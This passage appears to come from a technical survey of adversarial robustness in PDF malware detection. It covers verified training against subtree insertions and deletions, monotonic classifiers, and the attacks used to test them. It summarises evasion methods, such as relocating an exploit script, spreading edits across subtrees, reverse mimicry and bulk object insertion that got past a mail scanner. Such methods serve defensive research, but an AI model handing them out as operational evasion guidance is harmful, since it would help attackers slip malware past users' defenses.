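Some of these attacks adapted to the detector. Tong and colleagues reran EvadeML on each retrained detector, so it could search for that detector's weaknesses, and MalGAN also trains on the classifications of the detector it attacks. Reverse mimicry does not adapt, since it uses the same files against every detector. But none of the five attacks was designed by someone who knew that the developer had protected a short list of features and wanted to get around that protection.

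Such an attacker would look first at the words "on their own" in the definition. He can't change a conserved feature by itself, but he may be able to change it together with others. In the four-object file, he can't delete /OpenAction and leave the rest as it is. He may, however, be able to launch the script from a different part of the document, which would make /OpenAction unnecessary. EvadeML could in principle find such a change, but only by making several random edits that are each useless or harmful on their own. Because it discards most variants that stop working, a person who understands the format would have a better chance.

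This would not necessarily defeat the detector. The new location may also be on the protected list, as /Names is likely to be for scripts, or its path may be suspicious for other reasons. But the simulated attacker in the training loop must leave protected features unchanged, so it can never move a script from one protected path to another, and the detector is not trained on this kind of change.

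A new exploit could need none of the protected features. For example, one that uses a flaw in how a PDF reader handles fonts may need neither /OpenAction nor any script. The detector would have no protected feature that corresponds to the exploit until the developer collected working examples, repeated the deletion and replacement tests, and retrained it.

Features that are counts raise a different problem. The real-valued version of PDFrate counts the JavaScript markers in a file. An attacker may be able to reduce the count from five to one without breaking the exploit, but not to zero. The feature then has a minimum value instead of a fixed one, and the minimum may differ from file to file. Tong and colleagues say that finding meaningful conserved features may be inherently harder when the values are continuous.

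They also acknowledged that the simulated attack is only a local search, and that a better algorithm might find stronger examples to train on. They relied on retraining because they knew of no general method for directly optimizing an SVM with a curved boundary against the worst possible changes. They thought such a method might do better by exploiting the structure of the problem.

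## Training for provable robustness to inserted and deleted subtrees, 2020

By 2018, researchers could train neural networks directly against the worst possible changes, which Tong and colleagues hadn't known how to do with their SVM. In 2020, Chen and colleagues at Columbia University applied one of these methods to PDF malware. They set a bound on how an attacker may change a malicious file's tree. They then trained a network, aiming for a verifier to be able to prove, for every malicious training file, that no change within the bound produces a benign verdict. Retraining gives no such assurance because it covers only the changes that a particular attack found.

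Chen and colleagues aimed to make evasion harder, though they didn't expect to stop every attacker. EvadeML, EvadeHC and MalGAN all produce an evasive file through a series of edits, each of which inserts or deletes part of the tree. If no single edit of a given kind can change the verdict, the attacker has to find a combination that does. Some detectors in use can be evaded with a single edit. In slides on the work, the group describes a malicious PDF that got past Gmail's scanner after they inserted 12,188 objects in one place, under the root's Pages entry.

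Bounding the attacker's changes also helps limit false positives. Without a bound, an attacker could turn a malicious file into an exact copy of any benign one, so a detector trained to flag every possible result would have to flag every file. Chen and colleagues think the lack of a bound explains the high false positive rates in earlier retraining experiments, including the 85% that Evans reported.

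### Counting the subtrees that differ

The root of the four-object example file has three entries: Type, OpenAction and Pages. Each entry, together with everything below it, forms a subtree. Chen and colleagues define the subtree distance between two files as the number of different subtrees directly under their roots, whatever the size of those subtrees. They also give a formula:

d(x, x′) = #{(S ∪ S′) − (S ∩ S′)}

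where S and S′ are the sets of subtrees under the roots of x and x′, and # counts the members of a set.

The formula doesn't quite match the words. If the attacker adds a Metadata entry, S′ has one member that S lacks, and the distance is 1, as it should be. But suppose he pastes 200 pages under the existing Pages entry. The one-page subtree then belongs only to S and the 201-page subtree only to S′. Both are in the union and neither is in the intersection, so the formula gives 2. According to the text of the paper, this edit stays within distance one however long the document becomes. The experiments follow the text, and a definition that agrees with them is

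d(x, x′) = number of root entries whose subtrees differ between x and x′

where an entry that only one of the files has also counts as a difference. The training data contain 42 different root entries, so the distance runs from 0 to 42.

These edits both have a subtree distance of one, but they can change very different numbers of the detector's features. Adding pages can flip any of the 1,195 path features under Pages, depending on what the new pages contain, which allows up to 2^1,195 combinations. Inserting a Metadata entry can flip at most 4 features.

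The usual way to bound an attacker is to limit an L_p norm of the change. This suits images, where a small change to every pixel leaves the picture looking the same, but it works badly for binary features. For these, the L0 and L1 norms both equal the number of features flipped, and the L2 norm is the square root of that number. The L∞ norm is 1 for any change, so a limit on it allows either no change or any change.

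If the limit on the L1 norm is 4, the attacker may add the Metadata entry, but not a page that brings five new paths. The attacker may instead delete /OpenAction/JS and the Length and Filter entries below it, which uses three of the four allowed changes but destroys the exploit. Raising the limit to 1,195 would allow the attacker to insert any pages, but also to turn the example into any benign document that differs from it in at most 1,195 paths. No detector could flag all of those documents and still be useful.

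The subtree distance is defined on the file, so in principle it applies to any detector. Proving a detector's robustness, however, requires translating the distance bound into limits on the detector's features. For PDFrate, those limits would be nearly useless because inserted pages can raise the page count and other features almost indefinitely, and a network's output could be almost anything over such a range. Path features allow tighter limits because each can only be 0 or 1 and belongs to one known subtree.

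### Five properties

Chen and colleagues specified five robustness properties, each covering one kind of change listed below. A detector has a property for a given malicious file if no change of that kind makes it classify the file as benign.

| Property | What the attacker may do | Cases for the example file | Cases for the 6,867 training files |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Delete anything within one subtree | 3 | 30,655 |
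| B | Insert anything within one subtree | 42 | 288,414 |
| C | Delete anything within two subtrees | 3 | 62,445 |
| D | Insert anything within 41 subtrees | 42 | 288,414 |
| E | Insert anything anywhere | 1 | 6,867 |

A case is one choice of subtrees. The example file has three subtrees, so the attacker has three ways to choose one subtree to delete from and three ways to choose two. For insertion, he can choose any of the 42 subtrees, including those the file doesn't have yet. Under property D, he chooses the one subtree to leave unchanged. Going by the numbers for property A, a malicious training file has about 4.5 entries under its root on average.

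Each case covers every partial edit within the chosen subtrees. An attacker inserting under Pages, for instance, keeps all the existing paths and may add any or all of the others. An attacker deleting within OpenAction adds no paths and may remove as little as the script's Length entry or as much as the whole subtree. Each case gives every path's feature a range, which is [0, 1] if the attacker may change the path and a single value if not.

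A detector that has E for a file also has D and B, and one that has C also has A. But having both A and B doesn't guarantee protection against a mixture of deletion and insertion. Neither property covers an attacker who deletes the Length entry and also adds pages, or one who deletes some things under Pages and inserts others there. Chen and colleagues didn't specify a property for replacement because it can be viewed as a deletion followed by an insertion. However, the proof for B starts from the original file, not from one where something has already been deleted.

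Property E resembles monotonicity, which Incer and colleagues had earlier enforced in a malware detector. In a monotonic classifier, adding features cannot lower the malice score of any file, malicious or benign. Property E allows a malicious file's score to fall as long as the file is still classified as malicious, and it does not apply to benign files. Chen and colleagues preferred this weaker requirement because monotonicity had reduced the earlier detector's detection rate over time by 13%.

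### Harmless and impossible files

All five properties cover many files that would be useless to an attacker. If he adds the path /Names/JavaScript/Names/JS without the matching S entry, the new script won't run. If he deletes the OpenAction subtree from the example file, nothing starts the exploit. Some combinations of features, such as a path to a page's fonts without a path to the resource list that contains them, don't correspond to any file.

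Chen and colleagues couldn't run the files to exclude those that don't work, because a sandbox was too slow to use during training and 2^1,195 combinations are too many to test at any speed. Including these files doesn't invalidate a proof, because a detector that flags everything in the set also flags the files that work.

The robustness properties can cause false alarms. Property A requires the detector to flag what remains of the example file after OpenAction is deleted, which is a harmless document with one blank page. The detector would then also flag any real document with the same paths. Chen and colleagues accept this as long as the false positive rate on benign files stays low. That risk is reasonable for A, because ordinary documents usually contain fonts and other content that the stripped file lacks. It is greater for D and E, because an attacker who can insert nearly anything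 can make the file look much more like a real document.

Tong and colleagues had the same problem with harmless files and solved it by forbidding the simulated attacker to change the features an exploit needs, called conserved features. Chen and colleagues let the attacker delete the exploit but limit how many subtrees the deletions can affect. They therefore don't need a list of conserved features or the sandbox runs needed to make one.

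### Training on an upper bound

Ordinary training looks for the network weights θ that minimize the sum, over all training files x with labels y, of a loss L(y, f(x)). The loss is small if the network's output f(x) is confidently right and large if it is confidently wrong. *Robust optimization* replaces the loss on each file with the largest loss on any permitted version of it:

minimize over θ: the sum of max L(y, f(x̃)), where x̃ ranges over D(x)

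Here D(x) is the set of versions of x that the property allows. The inner problem is to find the version that gives the current network the highest loss. The outer problem is to adjust the weights to make that loss small. This is the defender's side of the Stackelberg game from the section on retraining.

With so many versions, nobody can find the exact maximum by trying them all. Retraining uses the worst version that an attack finds, which may be far from the worst there is. Chen and colleagues instead compute a number that the maximum can't exceed:

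loss found by an attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ computed bound

If the computed bound is low enough, every permitted version gets the right label, including versions that only future attacks might find. This guarantee holds only if the analysis is *sound*, meaning that its computed range contains every output the network can produce for a file in D(x).

Earlier work on images had found that training only for the worst case makes a network less accurate on unaltered inputs. Chen and colleagues therefore add the two losses with equal weight:

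L = L(y, f(x)) + max L(y, f(x̃))

They computed the cases in the table only for malicious files, so the properties place no direct requirement on benign ones. To train for more than one property, they mixed batches of cases from each.

The network has two hidden layers of 200 ReLU units, each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues chose a neural network mainly because the best methods for verified training were designed for neural networks. Random forests were less convenient because even ordinary retraining on evasive files requires manually adjusting the complexity of the trees.

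### A proof for one file

A much smaller network shows how the bound works. It has three path features:

- j is 1 if the file contains /OpenAction/JS
- r is 1 if it contains /Pages/Kids/Resources, a page's list of resources
- f is 1 if it contains /Pages/Kids/Resources/Font

Two ReLU units combine these into a score s, and the network labels a file malicious if s is zero or more:

```
z1 = 3j + 2r + f       h1 = max(0, z1)
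z2 = r + 2f − j        h2 = max(0, z2)

s = h1 − h2 − 2
```

The example file has the script but no resources or fonts, so j = 1 and r = f = 0. This gives h1 = 3, h2 = 0 and s = 1, so the detector classifies the file as malicious. An ordinary document with fonts and no script has j = 0 and r = f = 1. Its score is 3 − 3 − 2 = −2, so the detector classifies it as benign.

The verifier must determine whether an attacker can evade this network by inserting something under Pages. The attacker can't change j, but r and f can each take any value from 0 to 1. With only two free features, one could try all four combinations of 0 and 1, but the verifier has to use a method that would also work with 1,195 free features.

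The simplest method, plain intervals, computes the lowest and highest possible value at each step. Since z1 = 3 + 2r + f, it lies between 3 and 6, and so does h1. Since z2 = r + 2f − 1, it lies between −1 and 2, so h2 lies between 0 and 2. The lowest possible score would then be 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 and the highest 6 − 0 − 2 = 4. The range [−1, 4] includes negative scores, so this method can't prove that the file stays detected.

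No permitted change actually gives a score of −1, because h1 is 3 only when r and f are both 0, and h2 is 2 only when both are 1. Plain intervals don't account for both units depending on the same features.

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) addressed this problem by keeping a formula for each unit instead of just a lower and upper bound. One of its examples is a small network that steers an aircraft, using the distance x of an intruder (from 4 to 6) and its angle y (from 1 to 5). Two units compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output is the difference. Subtracting their plain intervals gives a range of 0 to 22. Subtracting the formulas first gives x + 2y, which ranges only from 6 to 16. The narrower range is enough to prove that the output stays below 20.

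This is straightforward if both units are always positive, because a ReLU then passes its input through unchanged. In the toy detector, z1 is at least 3, so h1 is exactly 3 + 2r + f. But z2 can be negative or positive, so no single linear formula describes h2. The 2018 method then falls back on the plain range from 0 to 2, and the lower bound on the score is still −1.

In a second paper, *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), the group kept more of the information by enclosing such a unit between two parallel lines. If z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

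u/(u − l) × z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u/(u − l) × (z − l)

For z2, l is −1 and u is 2, so the slope is 2/3. The upper line gives

h2 ≤ (2/3)(z2 + 1) = (2/3)(r + 2f)

To find the lowest possible score, the verifier uses this largest value of h2:

s ≥ (3 + 2r + f) − (2/3)(r + 2f) − 2 = 1 + (4/3)r − (1/3)f

The right-hand side is smallest when r = 0 and f = 1, where it equals 2/3. The score therefore can't fall below 2/3, which proves that the network flags the file whatever the attacker inserts under Pages.

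The four combinations of r and f have scores of 1, 3, 1 and 2, so the lower bound of 2/3 is slightly below the true minimum. The bound is also lowest at a combination that is impossible in a real file, since it has fonts but no resource list. Neither problem affects the result here, but if the margin were slightly smaller, either could make the verifier fail to certify a safe file.

The lines improve the result by keeping r and f in the formula, so that r and f partly cancel when the verifier subtracts h2 from h1. They don't describe h2 on its own any better than the plain range does, since they allow values from −2/3 to 2 and a ReLU can't output a negative number. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the lines removed about 60% more of the overestimation than the earlier symbolic method. Reducing errors in early layers is especially useful because those errors grow as they pass through later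 layers.

Another remedy is to split the ranges and analyze the parts separately. With plain intervals, treating f = 0 and f = 1 as two cases raises the lower bound in the toy network from −1 to 0, which is just enough for a proof. But splitting becomes much less effective as the number of free features grows, and a change to Pages can involve more than a thousand of them.

The proof above covers one of 42 cases. For the file to have property B, the verifier must also succeed for every other root entry. The file counts toward the verified robust accuracy for B only if the verifier succeeds in all 42 cases.

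Training uses the same bound. For a malicious file, the standard two-class loss is ln(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the difference between the malicious and benign outputs. The toy network's loss on the original file is 0.31, and its worst-case loss, with s = 2/3, is at most 0.41, for a total of 0.73. Plain intervals would have put the worst-case loss at 1.31. Much of the training would then go toward correcting an error that can't happen, which could reduce accuracy on real files. The bound on the loss is a formula containing the weights, so the training algorithm can adjust them to lower it.

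The toy network doesn't have property A. If the attacker deletes the script, j falls to 0 and the score drops to −2. Training for property A would raise the score of this almost empty document until the network classified it as malicious. The network could still classify documents with fonts as benign, because r and f would distinguish them.

### What a proof takes for granted

A proof covers only the features that the network receives, so it does not apply to a file whose features are wrong. A program must parse the PDF to compute structural paths, and it may read a damaged or unusual file differently from the victim's PDF reader. In *Extract Me If You Can*, Carmony, Zhang and colleagues (2016) argue that the format's complexity leaves a great deal of room for such differences. According to Liu and colleagues, Carmony's group tested several parsers on malware and found that each failed on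 hundreds of files. Some exploits rely on malformed files, which the parser may reject even though the malicious code still runs in the reader.

A plausible but incorrect parse tree is worse than a parser failure, which an operator can notice and respond to by blocking the file. An attacker who hides the OpenAction entry from the parser, but not from the PDF reader, has in effect deleted it from the features without breaking the exploit. Hiding several subtrees at once might exceed the bound. Chen and colleagues used a parser adapted to malformed malware, which handled all but 29 of the 6,896 malicious training files and all but 32 of the 3,448 test files. The proofs don't cover the 61 files it couldn't process.

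The bound also applies to the parsed tree, which can change in more places than the attacker edits. Each object appears in the tree at its shortest path from the root. If the attacker adds a reference under Metadata that leads more directly to an object under Pages, the object moves to the Metadata subtree. This single edit appears in the features as an insertion under Metadata and a deletion under Pages, a combination that neither A nor B covers. When Chen and colleagues generated the deletion cases, they partly accounted for shared objects by keeping any object that another part of the file still referred to.

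Each proof also starts from a particular malicious file. None of the five properties limits changes to benign files, so the proofs don't cover reverse mimicry. A malicious file that nobody has analyzed has no proof. A verifier that certifies 99% of a test set can be expected to certify a similar share of new malware only if the new files resemble the test files.

The operator can't look up a proof for an incoming file, because he doesn't know which original, if any, the attacker started from. From a benign verdict, he can conclude only that the file is not a permitted variation of any malicious file the verifier has certified. It could still be a variation of an uncertified malicious file, or a certified one with changes in more subtrees than the proof allows.

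*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by some of the same researchers, calls guarantees of this kind *local*. It points out that malware changes over time, and that an attacker may deliberately choose a starting file for which the guarantee fails. A *global* property, such as monotonicity, holds for every possible input, so it doesn't depend on which files the developer has collected. The paper describes a way to train classifiers with several other global properties, such as a limit on how much any one easily changed feature can affect the score. Its experiments covered web pages that secretly mine cryptocurrency, Twitter spam accounts and spam links, but not PDFs.

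## What the proofs covered and how attackers went around them

Chen and colleagues trained seven verified networks and compared them with twelve other detectors on the same Contagio files. Each network's name lists the properties it trained on, so Robust A+B trained on deletion within one subtree (A) and insertion within one subtree (B). The table covers six of the detectors. Columns A to E give the verified robust accuracy (VRA), in percent, on 3,416 malicious test files.

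| Detector | Accuracy (%) | FPR (%) | A: delete in 1 subtree | B: insert in 1 | C: delete in 2 | D: insert in 41 | E: insert anywhere | Training (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 99.95 | 0.07 | 90.25 | 0 | 49.82 | 0 | 0 | under 1 |
| Network retrained on A and B | 99.92 | 0.15 | 98.51 | 0 | 87.47 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Voting ensemble | 99.87 | 0.26 | 97.22 | 99.97 | 7.43 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
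| Monotonic classifier, 100 trees | 99.04 | 1.78 | 7.67 | 99.04 | 0 | 99.04 | 99.04 | 1 |
| Robust A+B | 99.74 | 0.56 | 99.68 | 91.86 | 85.28 | 0 | 0 | 84 |
| Robust A+B+E | 99.15 | 1.89 | 99.03 | 99.00 | 58.58 | 88.96 | 88.99 | 84 |

Chen and colleagues present Robust A+B as their best model. It raised false alarms on 15 of the 2,698 benign test files, a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.56%, while the plain network raised 2. Training took 84 minutes on a desktop computer, whereas Tong and colleagues needed six days to retrain SL2013 against EvadeML. Most of the 84 minutes went into property B, which has 42 cases for every malicious file. Training a network on E alone, with one case per file, took 6 minutes.

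The paper's abstract gives an average VRA of 92.27% "over three properties". These are A, B and C, so the average leaves out the two on which Robust A+B scored zero. The conclusion gives 99.68% and 85.28% as the results for insertion and deletion, but both are for deletion. The talk slides correctly give 91.86% for insertion.

The 91.86% probably understates how well Robust A+B resists insertions under one entry. A gradient attack limited to such insertions failed on 99.97% of the files, so the true figure lies between 91.86% and 99.97%. The verifier can underestimate robustness, as it did for the network trained on E alone. That network had a VRA of 99.21% on E but only 91.86% on B. Since E allows every insertion that B allows, the network's true robustness on B must be at least 99.21%.

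### Why the properties conflict

Without robust training, the network had a VRA of 90% on A and zero on B. This is probably because much of the malware in the Contagio archive contains little besides its exploit, so a network can learn to treat a lack of ordinary content as a sign of malware. Deleting something from such a file leaves it with even less content, so the network still flags it, but an attacker can add the missing content with a single insertion.

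A network that has to withstand insertions can't rely on paths being absent, so it has to depend on the paths present in the malware, which an attacker can delete. Robust B had a VRA of 99.77% on B, but 46.43% on A and 1.26% on C, well below the plain network. Robust D's VRA fell to 18% on A. By contrast, training on A raised the VRA on C to 89.43%, although the network never trained on C, and left the VRA on B at zero.

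Chen and colleagues gave one network both kinds of protection by alternating small batches of training cases for A and B. The resulting model, Robust A+B, still scored zero on D and E. Adding E to the training raised both scores to 89%, but verified robust accuracy on C fell from 85.28% to 58.58% and the false positive rate more than tripled.

Property E raises the false positive rate (FPR) because it is so broad. A detector with E for the four-object example file must flag every document that contains all of that file's paths, whatever else is in it. That would include a harmless form that runs a compressed script on opening. Broader deletion properties also raised the FPR, from 0.33% for Robust A to 1.04% for Robust C.

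### Retraining on whole subtrees

Chen and colleagues also tried a method that needed less computation, retraining the network on malicious files after deleting or adding whole subtrees. For deletions, this worked nearly as well as verified training and caused fewer false alarms. A network retrained on single deletions had a VRA of 99.24% on A, with the same FPR as the plain network. Retraining worked for deletions because any partial deletion lies between the original file and the file with the whole subtree gone, and the network had trained on both. Most malicious files also have few paths to delete.

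The method failed for insertions. A full insertion under Pages switches on as many as 1,195 features at once, so training on it does little to prepare the network for an attacker who adds 30 of them. After retraining on B alone, the network resisted a gradient attack limited to B on only 9.57% of the files, and its VRA on A and C dropped below the plain network's.

Retraining on A and B together raised the score against that gradient attack to 84.6%, as the first section described, but the VRA on B stayed at zero. A better search might find an evasive insertion for most of the files, or the verifier's bounds might be too loose for this network, which wasn't trained to keep them tight. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

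### Voting on copies with a subtree removed

Smutz and Stavrou counted the votes of many decision trees on one file. Chen and colleagues' voting ensemble instead runs a single network on several copies of the file, each with a different root entry removed. It labels the file malicious if the network flags at least one copy.

If an attacker pastes 200 pages into the example file, the ensemble makes three copies, one without Type, one without OpenAction and one without Pages. The copy without Pages contains none of the pasted pages, only the Type entry and the OpenAction subtree with its script. Chen and colleagues trained the network on files with one subtree missing, so it is likely to flag this copy.

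They therefore set the ensemble's VRA on B equal to its detection rate for malicious files, 99.97%, without using the verifier. The argument has a small gap, because the network has to flag only one copy to detect the original file, and that might be the copy without Type, whereas resisting the pasted pages requires it to flag the copy without Pages. The difference is probably slight in practice, because a gradient attack that could delete anything within one subtree failed against the underlying network on 99.5% of the files.

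The protection ends when the attacker inserts something under two root entries, because every copy then contains at least one of the insertions. The ensemble also does badly on C because most malicious files have few root entries, so little is left after the attacker deletes two and the ensemble removes another.

Chen and colleagues tried to cover D with a second ensemble, which examines each subtree separately and flags the file if any looks malicious. An attacker limited by D must leave one subtree unchanged, but can leave a harmless one, such as Type, and alter the subtree that holds the script. The ensemble was highly accurate on ordinary files, but its VRA was zero on all five properties.

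### Monotonic classifiers

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, proposed a detector that resists every insertion by design. It satisfies

if xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ for every feature i, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

where f is the malice score. To evade such a detector, as Microsoft explains in an article on these models, an attacker would have to remove malicious features.

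Incer and colleagues worked with Windows programs and first sorted the features by how an attacker could change them. They discarded those that were easy to change in both directions, such as the network addresses a program contacts. They kept those that were easy to change in only one direction, and reversed some so that the easy change always counted as an increase. For example, a malware author can strip a trusted company's digital signature from a program but can hardly obtain one, so the feature is 1 when the signature is missing. About half of the 200,000 features remained.

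They then trained boosted trees, a sequence of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it, under the monotonic constraint. They used scans from before a given date for training and the next 40,000 scans for testing. Over five such dates, the monotonic classifier detected an average of 61.9% of the malware at an FPR of 1.0%, while an ordinary classifier detected 74.6% at 0.9%. Incer and colleagues call this difference of about 13 percentage points the "cost of security". But the ordinary classifier also used the features discarded for the monotonic one, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the constraint from the effect of discarding features.

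Combining the monotonic classifier with an ordinary one recovered most of the loss. The combination flags a program if either classifier does, and both use stricter thresholds to keep the total false positive rate near 1%. One such combination detected 73% of the malware. The monotonic classifier caught 56%, and an attacker can't evade it with the changes that Incer and colleagues consider easy. The ordinary classifier caught the other 17%, but an attacker could evade it.

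Chen and colleagues applied the same constraint to boosted trees that use structural paths. On the small Contagio collection, accuracy fell by only about one percentage point, but the FPR rose to 1.78%. As with property E, the FPR rose because a monotonic classifier that flags the example file has to flag every document that contains all of that file's paths. Fonts and metadata can't lower a document's malice score.

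The VRA for insertions follows from the constraint, so it needs no verifier. Chen and colleagues set it equal to the classifier's overall accuracy of 99.04%, which includes errors on benign files. The relevant figure is the share of malicious files that the classifier detects, which works out to about 99.7%.

Monotonic classifiers are vulnerable to deletion because they can't count a missing path as evidence of malware and can use only the paths that are present. The monotonic classifier's VRA was 7.67% on A and zero on C. Chen and colleagues also don't describe selecting features as Incer and colleagues did in 2018. For example, the 2018 rule would have excluded the path to the script's Length entry, because an attacker can add or delete that entry freely.

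*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) later proved that any robust classifier can be rewritten as a monotonic one by suitably processing its features. It proposed learning that processing together with the classifier instead of sorting the features by hand.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, built a monotonic detector for Android apps called MalSets. Many detectors in effect add up a weight for each feature, so enough benign features can outweigh the malicious ones. MalSets turns each feature into a list of numbers and keeps only the largest value at each position. Adding features can never lower these values, and a monotonic final stage turns them into a score, so added features can't lower the score either. The stage that produces the numbers has no such constraint, so it can learn freely which features matter. None of the five families of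 attack that Herzog and colleagues tried evaded MalSets, and it performed about as well as the best ordinary detectors on unaltered apps. However, all five families only added content. The paper leaves deletion out of scope and notes that evasion of PDF detectors also involves deleting content.

### Attacks on feature values

The proofs cover only a list of permitted changes, and a real attacker can make others. Chen and colleagues tested their detectors against five attacks that were not restricted to that list. Two altered feature values, and three produced working files.

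The gradient attack used the network's weights and could flip any feature. It needed at most 19 flips to make any file evade the plain network. After 200,000 iterations, Robust A+B still classified 7.38% of the files as malicious, compared with 0.32% for the retrained network and zero for Robust A+B+E. These figures are the basis for the abstract's statement that the verified model was 7% more robust than any of the others against attackers with full knowledge.

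The 7% lead is weak evidence because the score for Robust A+B stopped changing after 60 iterations, which suggests that the attack got stuck on the remaining files. Biggio and colleagues had the same problem in 2013 when attacking networks whose scores were almost flat. An attack with a better search, or several starting points, might well have succeeded on the rest. In any case, 15 flips were enough to evade Robust A+B on about 89% of the files.

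When Chen and colleagues turned the altered feature values back into PDFs, no working file evaded Robust A+B, but the plain network did nearly as well at 98.78%. The attack usually destroyed the exploit, so this test is a poor way to compare the two networks.

Gradient attacks don't work on trees, so Chen and colleagues attacked the monotonic classifiers with a solver. The attack translates the trees into equations and inequalities and finds the smallest number of feature changes that produces a benign verdict. It succeeded on all 3,416 files against all four classifiers, with at most 15 changes per file. Against the smallest classifier, which had 10 trees, 6 changes were always enough.

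None of the rebuilt files was still malicious, because the solver always removed the exploit. This is expected from the classifier's design, since the attacker has to delete something to lower the score, and deleting the script's paths lowers it most. The solver therefore proved only that a harmless version of each file could pass as benign.

Chen and colleagues conclude from these two tests that Robust A+B is more robust than the monotonic classifiers, since it still caught 10.54% of the files after 15 changes and they caught none. But the solver used on the monotonic classifiers finds the smallest number of changes that works, while the gradient attack used on Robust A+B may miss a smaller set of changes. An exact search could have lowered Robust A+B's score too.

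### Attacks with working files

The remaining attacks kept only files that still behaved maliciously in a sandbox, so they are a better test. Chen and colleagues improved EvadeML by making it choose donor objects that would change the detector's features, because the original attack often inserted material that had no effect on any structural path. They also made it keep a more varied set of candidates, so that the search was less likely to get stuck. They ran the attack on 495 malicious files in rounds until it had produced an evasive version of each.

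It succeeded on every file against the plain network, the retrained network, the voting ensemble and Robust A+B. The table shows how much it had to change the files. An edit is one insertion, deletion or replacement of an object.

| Detector | Features changed, easiest file | Features changed, hardest file | Edits, hardest file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 49 | 133 | 2 |
| Network retrained on A and B | 39 | 252 | 6 |
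| Voting ensemble | 134 | 300 | 7 |
| Robust A+B | 159 | 475 | 43 |

A single edit evaded the plain network on 99.6% of the files, while the median file needed 11 edits to evade Robust A+B. Verified training therefore forced the attack to find combinations of edits, as intended. The medians differ by a factor of 11, but the abstract's figure of "21 times more" edits compares the hardest file for each network, so it depends on a single file in each case.

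The number of features changed is a less useful measure of an attacker's effort. The gradient attack evaded the plain network by changing at most 19 features. This attack changed at least 49, but only because it pasted in whole pieces of benign files.

The attack had little success against the monotonic classifier and Robust A+B+E. Deletions lowered both models' scores but sometimes removed the exploit, and the sandbox then rejected the file.

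### Attacks designed for each defense

Chen and colleagues then designed an adaptive attack for each of the three strongest detectors. Evading the monotonic classifier required deleting something suspicious without losing the exploit, so they added an edit that moves the script to another place in the document where the PDF reader will also run it. The old path disappears, so the monotonic guarantee no longer applies, and the new path may carry less weight.

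A single move evaded the 100-tree monotonic classifier on about 70% of the files. Adding deletions to the attack raised this to 100%, with no more than 10 feature changes. The same kind of edit might also work against Tong and colleagues' conserved features, but Chen and colleagues didn't try it on that detector.

Moving the script didn't evade Robust A+B. Chen and colleagues attribute this to properties A and B, which cover deletion and insertion. Strictly, neither property covers moving the script from one subtree to another, because a move combines a deletion and an insertion. The network was trained to withstand each change separately, which seems to have been enough here, but there was no proof that it would be.

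The attack on Robust A+B spread out its edits by recording which subtrees it had already changed and favoring new ones, so it quickly went beyond the one or two subtrees that the proofs cover. It defeated the network. Using knowledge of the defense reduced the median number of edits from 11 to 8, although the median number of changed features rose from 228 to 289.

According to Chen and colleagues, the adaptive attacks needed 3.7 times as many edits and 10 times as many feature changes to evade Robust A+B as to evade the monotonic classifier. The feature ratio is partly due to differences between the attacks. Moving a script affects a handful of paths, whereas spreading insertions over many subtrees affects hundreds.

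Chen and colleagues attacked Robust A+B+E by both moving the script and spreading the edits. After three weeks, the attack had evaded the network on 56% of the files, using up to 14 edits each. It then stalled because its candidates had become too similar. They say the attack would need further improvement to evade the network completely, so the remaining 44% is an upper limit on robustness.

The last attack was reverse mimicry, which the proofs don't cover. Chen and colleagues inserted malicious payloads into a benign PDF and kept the 250 files that still worked. Robust A+B, the plain network, the retrained network and the voting ensemble caught none of them. Robust A+B+E caught 50.8% and the monotonic classifier 48.8%, a difference of 5 files.

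These two detectors did better because both had learned not to let added content offset a malicious payload. They still missed half the files, probably because a transplanted payload brings along only some of the suspicious paths that surrounded it in the original malware. Chen and colleagues suggest also training detectors to satisfy a small insertion property for benign files, but didn't test this.

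### How much the extra cost is worth

In their talk, Chen and colleagues say that attackers without limits "can always evade the classifier". Their defense makes evasion harder, so its value depends on how much work an attacker actually has to do.

The attacks took little computing power. They ran on a single desktop computer with a graphics card from 2017 and a sandbox of 32 virtual machines. The improved version of EvadeML took between three days and two weeks per detector, or an average of 9 to 41 minutes for each of the 495 files. An attacker needs only one file that works, and can send it to many victims. He can also speed up the search by renting more virtual machines, since the sandbox can test different variants at the same time.

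The search also made random edits and used the sandbox to find out which of them had broken the exploit. Someone who understands the PDF format can skip much of this trial and error, as the adaptive attack on the monotonic classifier showed. Chen and colleagues identified, partly by hand, the places to which a script could be moved, and could then use the same places for every file.

Needing more edits to evade detection could hinder an attacker more if they have no good copy of the detector to test variants on privately and must submit each one to the real detector, for example through a mail service that limits or monitors submissions.

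The verified results will stay valid longer than the figures for attack effort. If the verifier has certified a file for property B, no insertion under a single root entry can let it evade that network, however fast computers become. This rules out attacks like the one that got past Gmail's scanner with one insertion under Pages. Robust A+B has no proof for insertions under two entries, though, and an attacker who knows this has little reason to insert under only one.

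Later tests of Robust A+B+E gave similar results. In *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries*, Liu and colleagues attacked the trained model that Chen and colleagues had released. A gradient attack that flipped path features reduced its score to zero, as in the original experiments. A genetic search with access only to the detector's output scores, and a limit of 1,000 queries, left it at 81%. Both attacks changed feature values without checking that the exploit still worked. In a sandbox-checked test of reverse mimicry, the network caught just over half the files, about the same as in 2020.

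Liu and colleagues ran the same attacks on Tong and colleagues' version of Hidost with conserved features. It scored 94% against the gradient attack but 71% against the genetic search, which used less information about the detector. An attacker with full knowledge could also have run the genetic search, so the detector's true score against such an attacker can't be above 71%. The detector also caught just over half of the reverse mimicry files, whereas Tong and colleagues had reported 97% for theirs. Results for this attack evidently depend heavily on the payloads and benign files the tester chooses.

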